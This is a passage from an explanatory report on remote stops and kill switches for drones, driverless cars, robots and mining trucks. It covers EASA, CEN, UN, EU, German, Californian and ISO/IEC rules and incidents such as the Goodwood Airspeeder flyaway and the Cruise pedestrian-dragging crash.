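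Segregation is therefore the stronger of the two approaches against faulty planning software, because nobody has to predict what the planner will do. Neither approach is enough if the stop has already failed unnoticed when the drone goes astray, because separate wiring doesn't prevent two separate failures from both happening.

Commenters also disagreed about whether to trust operators' declarations. Abionica Solutions wanted a competent third party to verify any system used for enhanced containment. Poland's aviation authority objected that most operators could not meet the technical requirements because of cost and a lack of products on the market. Wing Aviation, the drone delivery company, said EASA had shown no safety problem in approved operations that justified the new restrictions. EASA cut back the end-to-end tests and kept the declaration, but let operators apply for verification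 if they wished.

### The draft European standard

EN 4709-006 is a planned standard for the stops on class C5 and C6 drones, the labelled models that the standard scenarios require. It went to a formal vote in April 2026. The details here come from *Aerospace series* (2023), a draft that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published for comment, so the final text may differ.

The draft defines independence by its purpose, which is to ensure that no failure can both create a need to end the flight and prevent the stop from ending it. Its checklist asks for segregation and judges it by whether a single failure could defeat the stop, combining two ideas that EASA kept separate. The draft also requires 10 activations on the ground and 20 in flight, with drop tests to check how the drone comes down.

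Some of the alternatives the draft allows are lenient. For example, it treats two separate radio links as equivalent to independent links even if each carries both control and termination commands. This protects against a broken radio, but not against a fault in any software that handles messages from both links.

If a design is too complex to check on paper, the manufacturer can disconnect or short-circuit components and see whether the stop still works. Neither fault resembles planning software that keeps running but issues bad commands, and such software faults are hardest to find in the complex designs that qualify for this alternative. CEN's draft does not cover cybersecurity, so a stop could comply without any protection against an attacker who jams or forges its signal.

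### The United States has yet to decide

Most commercial drone operators in the US need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA's planned Part 108 would make such flights routine. The proposal, published in August 2025, would keep drones at or below 400 feet and require takeoff from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

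The FAA has not yet issued Part 108 as a final rule. It sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, and the office still had it on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Its contents were not public when the FAA submitted it (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so it is still unknown whether the rule will require an independent means of termination. The launch ranges' standard already requires one on some drones, but only at those ranges.

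### The kill switch that failed at Goodwood

The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II was a 95-kilogram, four-propeller scale model of a planned racing aircraft. On 4 July 2019 its Australian developer flew it at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England in front of about 200 guests. A public event with 35,000 visitors was taking place about 2 kilometres away. Around 65 seconds after take-off, the remote pilot lost control. A colleague standing beside him tried to operate the kill switch, but it had no effect.

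The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, but nobody was hurt.

The kill switch had its own battery and used a different radio frequency and protocol from the flight controls, but the AAIB identified a relay as the common point between the two systems. When someone activated the kill switch, this relay was supposed to cut power to the flight controller, leaving the motors without commands and stopping them. The designers had wired the relay to stay closed unless the kill switch opened it, so that a fault in the kill switch would not bring the aircraft down, but this also meant that a dead kill switch looked the same as a working one.

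The circuit boards for the kill switch and the flight controls were also in the same box. The crew had taken that box from a second aircraft after a hard landing the day before and had not inspected the boards. The kill switch's board was a prototype connected with loose jumper wires, and it could have stopped working if any one of them came off.

The investigators could not establish exactly what went wrong, but they thought either radio interference or an onboard fault had cut the control link. As designed, the flight controller then held the last throttle setting and levelled the aircraft, which made it climb. After the crash, the investigators found that the relay and a battery lead had come off the kill switch's board. Once they reattached them, the switch worked every time.

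The kill switch had also passed its pre-flight check. But the crew had surveyed the flying area only for the control signal, not the kill switch's. The kill switch's transmitter hung from a laptop by a USB cable, and its link was one-way, so the crew could not tell whether the aircraft was still receiving the signal.

EASA wrote its guide three years later, and the Airspeeder would probably have passed most of the segregation checklist. It had a separate receiver, frequency band and ground unit, as well as a separate battery, which the guide doesn't require. But it had no way to show that the stop had become unavailable, and nobody had tested the stop at its maximum operating distance.

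The safety zone was also too small, even if the kill switch had worked. It was 45 metres wide, and spectators stood another 30 metres beyond it. The developer had calculated that the aircraft would travel 22 metres after losing power at its permitted speed of 11 metres per second, but had not allowed for reaction time. EASA's default reaction time of 3 seconds would add 33 metres, taking the aircraft past the edge of the zone. On the day, the aircraft reached 25 metres per second. At that speed it would have travelled about 125 metres, including the 3 seconds of reaction time.

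The UK's Civil Aviation Authority approved the flights the day before the accident without inspecting the aircraft or meeting the developer. It relied on a safety case that said the aircraft had passed an airworthiness assessment by the Australian regulator. The Australian regulator told the investigators that it had made no specific assessment. This is good evidence for the commenters who wanted someone other than the operator to verify a stop, although the Airspeeder was a much cruder aircraft than most of them had in mind.

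The AAIB made 15 recommendations. It asked the UK authority to set a minimum standard for drone safety systems and to review radio surveys for any system that depends on a radio link. It also recommended that the authority examine an unfamiliar drone and watch a test flight before authorising it. The AAIB asked both the UK authority and EASA to adopt design and reliability standards for all drones that can hit something with more than 80 joules of energy; the Airspeeder hit the ground with about 24,800 joules.

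The AAIB said in its analysis that the kill switch should have activated automatically when the control link failed, and that a relay wired the other way would have brought the aircraft down if the kill switch itself had failed. CEN's 2023 draft differs on the second point, since its checklist requires that losing the termination function does not by itself end the flight. That avoids crashing a healthy drone because of a brief radio fault, but it also lets the drone keep flying with no working stop. S-01 and S-02 flights take place over cleared ground, where the main loss from an unnecessary crash is the drone, so the AAIB's approach seems better for them.

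## What does a remote stop on a driverless car act through?

On most driverless cars, a remote stop acts through the automated driving system (ADS) that it is supposed to stop. A person elsewhere sends a message over a mobile network, a computer in the car receives it, and the ADS chooses where to stop and drives there. If the ADS malfunctions, the remote stop may fail too.

The UN, EU, German and Californian approaches to driverless cars rely on commands that the ADS or its operating company carries out, whereas EASA requires the stop on some drones to be independent of flight control. One reason for the difference is probably that a car needs its steering to stop in a safe place. A drone can be left to fall over cleared ground, but a car that loses power in the fast lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle to the traffic behind it.

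### Remote termination in the UN rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with largely the same content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. The record does not list pavement delivery robots among the vehicles covered.

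Neither text binds manufacturers yet. A United Nations notice (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. GTR 26 has no legal force of its own. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start bringing some or all of a GTR into national law and must notify the forum if it cannot.

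The UN text mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A British paper for the drafting group's October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), describes remote termination as disabling the automated driving system's features until someone rescinds the order. A feature is the system as applied to particular conditions, such as motorway driving or parking.

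A remote termination order stands until someone rescinds it, so it is more like grounding a type of aircraft than pressing a brake pedal. A company that discovered a dangerous fault in its motorway software could use such an order to keep all its cars from driving themselves on motorways until engineers fixed it. The order would keep parked cars from setting off, but a car already travelling at 100 kilometres per hour would still need somewhere to stop.

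A remote stop seems to act through the car's automated driving system (ADS). In September 2026 Britain listed remote termination as one reason for a car to enter a "mitigated risk condition", along with collisions, faults and leaving the conditions the system was designed for. This is the UN's term for the stopped state that a minimal risk manoeuvre aims for. Canada has proposed three examples (stopped in the lane, on the hard shoulder or in a parking space) and wants the text to require the ADS both to select one and to try to reach it. Remote termination of a moving car therefore requires the ADS to keep working for at least a few more seconds.

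Relying on the ADS to carry out a remote stop is good enough for many faults. Software that handles roadworks badly can probably still find a hard shoulder on a clear road. The stop is much less reliable if the ADS cannot detect what is in front of it, because the final manoeuvre then depends on the same faulty perception that prompted the order.

The drafters were still discussing the provision shortly before they agreed on the text. SAE International, an engineering standards body, submitted a proposal to clarify it on 4 December 2025, and Australia submitted a third revision of its own proposal on 22 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent the draft to the forum at its meeting on 19 to 23 January.

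### How a manufacturer would show that it works

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its reports from cars in service, and its safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

An authority reviewing a safety case could ask what happens to remote termination if the planning computer freezes. The manufacturer might point to a separate receiver wired to the brakes, or to evidence that the computer rarely freezes. Launch ranges leave less room for judgement because they combine a reliability figure with design rules and tests. The UN drafting group's mandate for the next phase requires new proposals to be "performance based and technology neutral", so a future version is unlikely to prescribe a separate radio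 or relay. It could still set a performance requirement that no single failure both endangers people and blocks the stop.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the US, supported the GTR but also objected that its general standard, driving at least as well as a competent and careful human, has no objective measure. US law requires federal safety standards to be objective because manufacturers test their own vehicles against them. An objective requirement would be easier to write for an independent stop than for good driving. A tester could halt the driving computer, send the stop command and measure how far the car travelled. This would cover a frozen computer, but a computer that keeps issuing bad commands is harder to reproduce.

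Reports from cars in service may eventually provide better evidence. The draft guidance on the UN rules would count an ADS as having failed if it does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. If manufacturers reported which of those failures followed a remote termination, authorities could estimate how often the command works on real roads. The drafters put off deciding how to treat a car that reaches its chosen stopping place and then contributes to a collision there.

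Responsibility could also become harder to trace. Britain and its vehicle approval agency have looked at approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. A carmaker could then buy an approved ADS and fit it to several models. According to the paper, the requirements would be difficult to split, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could be unclear. A remote stop could depend on both companies' parts, with the supplier's computer receiving the command and the carmaker's brakes carrying it out. Each company could have good evidence that its own part works but none that the connection between them does.

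### Switching off from the driver's seat

The UN drafters have faced a similar problem with people inside the car. Some automated cars have a driver's seat, and the person in it can ask to take over. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned that readers could take the UN text to require the ADS to start handing over whenever that person asks. For one class of system, they proposed that the ADS start a handover only if it determines that the person is available to drive. During the handover the ADS would reduce its control gradually, and could increase it again if the car became unsafe.

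This protects a passenger who knocks a switch while half asleep. It also means the ADS assesses the person who wants to turn it off, and a faulty ADS might assess them wrongly. A person in the driver's seat of a conventional car can at least use the brake pedal, but a remote operator has no pedal, and neither does a passenger in a car built without one.

### What the next UN version may settle

The same group will write the second version under a new mandate, and the first meeting under that mandate is due in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The first round of amendments is due by January 2028 and the last by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarised a list of subjects the first version did not address, which includes remote assistance and connectivity.

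The October British paper proposes starting with the vocabulary. It sorts remote support into four kinds:

| Kind | What the person outside the car does | What controls the car |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the ADS's features until someone rescinds the order | The ADS, until the car has stopped |
| Remote fleet management | Observes | The ADS |
| Remote assistance | Provides information | The ADS |
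| Remote driving | Drives | The person |

None of these bypasses the ADS to stop the car. Remote driving comes closest, because a person makes the driving decisions instead of the ADS, but it requires a working video link and enough time for that person to understand the scene.

The current text also uses the terms "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", which the drafters at first could not agree how to define. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes guidance proposed in July 2026 that would treat the two terms as the same. Both would cover help with tactical decisions, such as choosing a lane, while the ADS continues to do all the driving. The word "intervention" could easily mislead readers into thinking that the remote person can override the car.

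Britain suggests that later requirements might cover how the automated driving system (ADS) performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive. A broken link cuts off both remote assistance and the ability to stop the car remotely. If the car keeps driving normally without the link, it cannot receive a stop command, but making it stop whenever it loses the link would block roads each time the network drops out.

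Japan has asked the group to consider systems in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Its paper mentions that it is hard to see how such a model reaches decisions. An engineer adding a remote stop to such a car has to choose where the command enters. If the command is an extra input to the model, it works only if training has made the model respond to it correctly in every situation. If the command enters between the model and the steering and brakes, engineers can check the stop without understanding the model, but something other than the model must steer the car while it slows down.

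### European rules on remote operators

Regulation 2022/1426 (European Commission, 2022) already sets binding EU rules for how authorities approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. As quoted by DGITM (2024), the infrastructure directorate of the French transport ministry, the regulation defines a remote intervention operator as a person outside the vehicle who may do the tasks of an on-board operator, if the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator and it is safe to do so. The remote operator may not drive the vehicle, and the ADS continues to perform the driving task.

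Passengers may ask for a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the ADS carries that out too. During the manoeuvre, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage on a dry road. At that rate, once braking starts, a car needs 24 metres and about 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, and 96 metres and about 7 seconds from 100 kilometres per hour.

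Gentle braking makes sense for a planned stop because it protects standing passengers in a shuttle and gives the drivers behind time to react. The ADS can brake harder for a hazard it has detected, but an operator or passenger is most likely to need a stop when the ADS has missed one. At 50 kilometres per hour, braking twice as hard would shorten the braking distance by 12 metres.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, goes further by requiring a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who must be able to deactivate the automated driving function at any time. The vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It must do the same if its radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to the link, so jamming the link or driving into a tunnel should end the journey instead of leaving the car out of reach. But the vehicle still stops itself, and the law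 doesn't require a separate means of braking.

The European Commission amended its rules in 2026, partly to cover automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after its occupants have left. The new definition allows equipment in the car park, such as cameras and position markers, to help perform the driving task. The amendment also includes a test of deactivating the system from outside the vehicle during automated parking, which is the closest the EU rules come to testing a remote stop. The test shows that the command works on the vehicle as tested. Checking that it works independently of the driving computer would require repeating the test with that computer frozen, and again with it still commanding the car to drive.

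An independent stop is easier to build for automated parking because speeds are low, nobody needs to be inside, and a stationary car in a car park is unlikely to cause a serious collision. In some systems, the car park's computers work out the path and send it to the car by radio. The operator can then halt the car by switching off the transmitter, provided the car stops when it loses the signal and the switch is separate from the path-planning computer.

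### California and the US government

California's rules focus on emergencies. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, an emergency official can send a company an electronic message that marks out an area, such as the streets around a fire. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This is often called emergency geofencing.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and the cars may take longer to leave. A car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one already nearby could reach the fire before the instruction reaches the car. The instruction also works by changing the car's route, so it needs a planner that can locate the car and find a way out. It is of little use for a car that has stopped across a fire station entrance because its software cannot determine what to do next.

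Other California rules deal with individual cars. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Since 2018 the state has required each driverless test car to have a communication link that reports its location and status to a remote operator and lets the operator talk to passengers. Companies must explain to the police how to tell whether a car is in autonomous mode. These rules help an officer find a person who can act, but they don't specify what that person can make a misbehaving car do.

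There is a good argument for sending such commands through the ADS. British guidance on the UN rules lists instructions that police and other road safety agents might give, including to pull over, give way, move out of the way, avoid a particular road, stop after a collision and not overtake. Most of these require the car to keep driving, so a switch that cut power to the motors could not carry them out. The guidance lets manufacturers use remote intervention, or allow the officer to drive, instead of relying on the ADS to understand the instruction. An independent stop would still be a useful addition for a car that does not respond to any of these methods.

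The US government is at an earlier stage. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on remote assistance and operational oversight and on dealing with emergency responders. Comments close on 31 July 2027 unless the agency extends the period, and it plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter. The guidance will be voluntary, so a chapter recommending an independent stop would not oblige a company to fit one, although a state could make it a permit condition.

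### What remote staff can command

In 2024 Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet, described how its remote staff help its cars. When it is unclear how a car should proceed, for example because cones have closed a lane, the car sends a question and camera images to a staff member. That person can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path. The driving software takes this input into account but remains in control of the car throughout.

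Such guidance, like the instructions that French rules allow, is unreliable as an emergency stop when the software has failed. It also depends on someone noticing the problem. In February 2026 Waymo told Edward Markey, a US senator investigating remote operations, that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time. The fleet then had about 3,000 cars, or more than 40 for each assistant. At that ratio, the assistants have to rely mostly on the cars to signal when they need help, as with Woowa's delivery robots.

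Waymo's cars carry a second computer that can stop the car safely if the main one fails. Like other backups, it protects against broken hardware and crashed programs but does little if the main computer is running normally but making bad decisions.

Amazon-owned Zoox builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Through its remote support system, TeleGuidance, an operator gives the vehicle guidance, such as points to follow around an obstacle, and the vehicle does the driving. Since nobody on board can brake manually, the vehicle's own systems have to carry out any stop, whether a passenger or a remote operator requests it.

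Tesla and Baidu allow more direct control. Tesla told Markey in 2026 that its remote staff could drive a car at low speed as a last resort. Baidu, whose Apollo Go service operates mainly in China, has described a remote cockpit from which an operator drives over a 5G network when a car cannot proceed. A remote driver can brake without the planner's approval.

Remote driving provides an independent stop only if the commands reach the brakes without passing through the planning computer. If the car's modem sends commands straight to a separate brake controller, the remote driver could stop the car even when the planning computer has frozen. The controller would need a rule that the remote command overrides the planning computer's command when they conflict.

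Delay limits remote driving at high speed. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour moves 7 metres in that time. It moves further while the operator reacts and the command travels back. At 10 kilometres per hour, the car moves 70 centimetres in the same quarter-second, which helps explain why companies use remote driving mainly to move cars that are stuck.

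### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

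Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over is usually right because it clears the lane. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not correctly identify her. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed it so that the cars would stay still after a similar collision.

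The pull-over was a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is what many remote stops request. If an operator had told the car to reach a safe state just after the impact, the software might well have carried out the same manoeuvre. A stop that held the brakes on and cut power to the motors would have kept the car where it was.

A remote operator could hardly have acted in time, whatever the button was connected to. At those speeds the dragging lasted only a few seconds, in which a person already watching would have had to realize that someone was under the car and press the button. Cruise's staff learned of the collision from data the car sent afterwards. A better safeguard against this accident would have been a simple onboard rule that kept the car still after any collision until a person had checked around it.

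The draft GTR contained a rule of this kind. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes it as requiring a car, after a collision, to keep "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". Such a rule would have suited the Cruise car because it applies whatever the type of collision, and the car's software had detected the collision but misidentified its type. The Alliance objected that the rule seems to assume that emergency staff will arrive quickly, which is untrue of much of the United States. A car that waits 40 minutes in an unlit lane could cause a second crash. A remote operator could shorten the wait by permitting the car to move in place of the safety agent, but would need a good camera view of the car's surroundings, including the space under the car, where the woman was.

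### A rolling roadblock on the freeway

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. A year later, California barred it from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. In a rolling roadblock, police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, usually because of debris or a crash ahead. Software that has not recognised the tactic can treat a patrol car as just a slow vehicle with space beside it.

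Before anyone could have stopped that car remotely, they had to know what it was doing. If the car's software classified the patrol car as slow traffic, nothing would have prompted it to request help. The officers could see the problem, but they were driving, and would have had to call Waymo and identify the car. If Waymo had taken the full 30 seconds that California allows for answering, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour would have covered more than 400 metres before anyone answered.

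A Waymo employee who did get the message could probably have sent an instruction. According to the company's description of its remote staff, the instruction would have gone to the driving software, which had misread the roadblock. It might still have worked, because software that fails to recognise a police tactic may accept a person's input that the lanes ahead are closed. Remote assistance is therefore more likely to help in a case like this than in the Cruise collision, as long as someone calls early enough.

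Cutting power to the motors would have been a poor alternative because the car would have slowed to a halt in a live lane. The roadblock was holding back the traffic behind it, but if the car had already passed the patrol cars, it might have stopped among the debris or the people clearing it. The best result was for the car to drop back behind the police and follow them, which required a working driver, human or software.

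The freeway ban acts earlier than any of these commands. Waymo can comply by removing freeways from the roads its software may use when planning a route, so that a car never meets a rolling roadblock there. This reliably avoids a known weakness, but it depends on the planning software following its map, and it doesn't help a car that is already on the road when the weakness appears.

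## How do remote stops work on robots and off-road machines?

Factory machines had emergency stops long before they had planning software, so machinery standards treat stopping as a separate safety function. When someone presses the red button, the machine must stop regardless of what its program is doing. Remote stops on robots, warehouse vehicles and mining trucks come from this tradition, whereas a remote stop on a driverless car usually relies on the driving system to stop the car.

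Traditional emergency stop buttons are designed for machines that have people close enough to reach the button and that are harmless without power. A driverless mining truck may have nobody nearby, and a walking robot can fall when it loses power.

### What an emergency stop must do

The basic rules are in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. It must stay in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not set the machine moving.

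The override rule in effect requires independence, since a stop that the planning software can delay or refuse does not override it.

Two of the other rules are hard to meet together on a vehicle. The stop must not create additional hazards, and the person pressing the button must not have to think about the consequences. A bench saw can easily meet both, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't. ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

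ISO also forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. The stop works only if a person notices the danger and reacts, and a remote operator usually sees less than someone standing beside the machine. A delivery company should therefore not rely on its remote stop to keep robots from hitting people.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. In a category 0 stop, a robot arm loses power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its programmed path, according to the *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes such arms. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps its power while it slows down along that path, then loses power once it is still. In a category 2 stop, the power stays on, and the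 safety-related control system checks that the arm stays where it stopped.

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts. It needs a switch that cuts the power and brakes that engage when the power is off. Universal Robots arms use this stop when they exceed a safety limit or when the safety-related part of their control system develops a fault.

Category 1 is gentler, but software has to calculate how the arm should slow down. If that software has failed, the arm may not slow down at all. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, describes category 1 as disconnecting the power after a delay. If the timer for that delay is separate from the planning computer, bad commands can move the machine only until the delay ends. With a one-second delay, a delivery robot travelling at 15 kilometres per hour could go about 4 metres further before losing power.

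ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. In category 2 the motors still have power, so another fault could start them moving again.

### When the stop button has no cable

IEC 62745 covers wireless controls, such as the handheld radio that a crane operator carries. The current edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), distinguishes an active stop, which a stop message triggers, from a passive stop, which happens when the receiver gets no valid message. A valid message must pass the receiver's error checks and carry the receiver's address, so stray radio noise can't keep a machine running.

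*Cableless control of machinery*, a guide from the Dutch technology industry association FME, quotes the rule that a machine must stop automatically if no valid signal arrives within a set period, which should not exceed half a second. The Athena rescue robot's 300 milliseconds is within this limit. In half a second, a delivery robot at 15 kilometres per hour travels about 2 metres, and a mining truck at 40 kilometres per hour between 5 and 6 metres.

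When the period runs out, the receiver switches off its stop outputs, which connect to the machine's control system. Whether the stop is independent depends on the wiring after those outputs. If an output went only to the planning computer, the stop would not satisfy the override rule in ISO 13850, but an inspector who tested only the radio would miss the problem.

The standard also deals with corrupted messages. If interference changes the right bits, a receiver could read "stop" as "keep going". One way to comply with the basic rule is to show that fewer than one bad message in 100 million would get past the error checks, assuming that interference corrupts one bit in every 1,000. Safety functions must also meet an hourly limit:

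undetected errors per hour = chance of an undetected error per message × safety messages per hour × number of receivers

The rate of undetected message errors must be below 1% of the rate at which the stop function may fail dangerously. If a stop may fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours, undetected errors may occur no more than once in 10 million hours. A sender transmitting 20 times a second sends 72,000 messages an hour, so with one receiver, no more than about one message in 720 billion may contain an undetected error. That is over 7,000 times stricter than the basic rule. These limits don't cover missing messages, which the automatic stop handles.

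### What the 2025 draft changes

The IEC is revising the standard. Voting on a draft, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), closed in February 2026, and publication is forecast for June 2027. The draft adds clauses on the localisation of wireless controls and on cybersecurity, covering jamming and the replay of recorded messages. It also requires every system to have a way to prevent unauthorised use, which the 2017 edition requires only where needed.

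The draft sets a minimum safety rating for each safety function and requires that no single hardware fault disable the function. When a lost link returns, the receiver must ignore any command that could cause dangerous movement until it receives a neutral message, meaning one that commands no such movement. This protects people near the machine if the operator is still pushing the joystick when the link comes back.

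Both editions cover only the link between an operator's controls and the machine. A program on a company's server that stops a fleet when it detects a fault would probably fall outside the standard, since it is not an operator's control station. The half-second limit suits a factory radio better than a public mobile network, where any gap in coverage longer than that would stop the machine.

### Why the machine keeps a wired stop

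ISO 13850, as quoted by Bastiaans and colleagues, requires a machine with a wireless emergency stop to have at least one emergency stop permanently available on the machine as well. The handheld unit might have a flat battery or be out of range, and someone in danger might grab it without knowing that it is switched off. Manufacturers must therefore make clear which buttons work, for example by lighting a button only while it is active. Under the IEC draft, too, a wireless emergency stop must not be the only one on a machine.

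Restarting can also require someone on site. Unless the operator can observe everything the stop affects, there must be an additional reset control on or around the machine, so that someone can confirm the reason for the stop has gone. The quoted rule doesn't make clear whether a camera view is enough. If it isn't, a delivery company would have to send someone to every robot it stopped this way. That would be safer for anyone trapped under a robot, but operators may hesitate to press the button if each stop means sending someone out.

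Many remote operators work at ordinary computers, where a stop icon in a web browser depends on the browser, the operating system and the network all working at that moment. Bastiaans and colleagues would let an ordinary phone or tablet command a routine controlled stop, but would require extra hardware and signal verification for an emergency stop. Their advice excludes autonomous machines, but the same reasoning applies to them.

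### Warehouse vehicles and factory robots

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless forklifts, carts and other warehouse vehicles. *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, lists several stops that need no remote operator. The brakes must engage if the truck loses power or loses control of its speed or steering. The truck must also stop if it exceeds its rated speed, and it must be able to stop within the distance at which it detects people. It also needs an emergency stop that meets ISO 13850.

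ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) uses the term protective stop for a safety-related stop triggered by a protective device, such as a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive bumper. It also defines muting, the temporary automatic suspension of a safety function. A truck collecting a pallet might need muting because its scanner would otherwise detect the pallet as an obstacle. If the navigation software controls muting, an error in the truck's location could mute the scanner in the wrong aisle and leave people there undetected. The scanner would then no longer be independent of that software, even with its own wiring to the brakes. A separate sensor that recognises the loading point would reduce this risk.

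The standard excludes remotely controlled trucks and does not cover the additional hazards of operating in public spaces or on public roads. It relies on a prepared area with known floors, marked zones and trained staff. A delivery robot on a pavement has none of these, even if it looks much like a warehouse cart. ISO has listed the standard for revision.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, mostly arms in factories. ISO published a new edition in 2025, with one part for the robot's manufacturer and another for the company that installs it. The standard distinguishes the emergency stop, which a person triggers, from the protective stop, which a safeguard triggers, for instance when someone opens a gate in the fence. A protective stop can be category 2, which leaves the power on so the arm can resume work once the person has left and the safeguard is back in place.

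Someone programming a robot arm from inside the safety fence typically holds a three-position switch, and the arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. This is a form of stop on loss of signal, where the signal is a hand holding the switch in the middle position. Like much of factory safety practice, it depends on having someone beside the machine.

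### Stopping a 500-tonne truck

Loaded driverless haul trucks in mines can weigh more than 500 tonnes, and nobody can safely approach a moving one to press a stop button. *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (ISO 17757:2019) covers these trucks and other autonomous machines on work sites. ISO reviewed it in 2024 and kept it unchanged.

ISO requires every such machine to have a means of halting it from a safe distance. Each operator who supervises machines remotely must have an "all-stop" that halts all of them. If the risk assessment shows a need, the site must also have a separate remote stop that lets a person halt every machine within a set range of a portable device.

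A worker with the portable device doesn't have to phone anyone, as the police at the Waymo roadblock would have had to. A surveyor who sees a haul truck coming the wrong way can press a button to stop every truck nearby, without knowing which one is at fault or who supervises it. A mine can allow this because everyone on the site is trained and access is controlled, whereas on a city street anyone who obtained such a device could stop the traffic.

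ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the withdrawn first edition, defined the all-stop as covering every machine in the autonomous operating zone, the area where machines may drive themselves. The 2019 definition covers only the machines that the operator supervises. The narrower definition means less interrupted work at a large mine with several operators, but an operator who notices a colleague's truck heading for someone may have to alert that colleague before the truck can be stopped.

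Suppliers should state the expected and maximum delay before the all-stop or remote stop activates the brakes. These figures are essential because the braking test for autonomous machines starts only when the brakes receive the on-board command, so it leaves out the time the message takes to travel from the control room. If the message takes 2 seconds, a truck at 40 kilometres per hour covers 22 metres before the tested stopping distance begins.

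ISO 17757 is less demanding about independence. Autonomous machines brake through electronic commands from their control system. The machine must be able to stop itself using onboard equipment, and the safety-related parts of its controls must meet a suitable safety rating. But the clauses on remote stopping do not require a separate receiver or a separate way of applying the brakes. The portable stop must be distinct from the all-stop, but both could send their commands through the same computer on the truck, depending on the manufacturer's design and the risk assessment.

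### Two haul trucks that moved again

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a near miss involving two driverless haul trucks. A trailer that provided their wireless coverage failed, and the trucks lost communication and stopped, as designed. Two operators went out to recover them manually. As the operators tried to board, the trucks unexpectedly drove forward.

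The stop on loss of signal worked, but the trucks didn't stay stopped. A truck that has stopped because it lost its network connection looks much like one that is safe to climb, but it could start moving while someone is on the ladder. ISO 17757 addresses this by requiring an approach mode, in which the machine will not move unless someone on board intervenes, and a way to show that the machine is in that mode. IEC 60204-1 also forbids a machine from restarting just because its wireless link has returned.

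In recommendations that the State Mining Engineer approved in May 2021, WorkSafe WA called for clearly defined safe states that people in the field can recognise. It told mines to assess the risk before letting staff override safety controls. It also suggested that they consider moving stranded trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, so that people might not have to board them. That would need a working link to the truck, so it might not help while the network that stranded it is still down.

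### What EU law will require of remote supervisors

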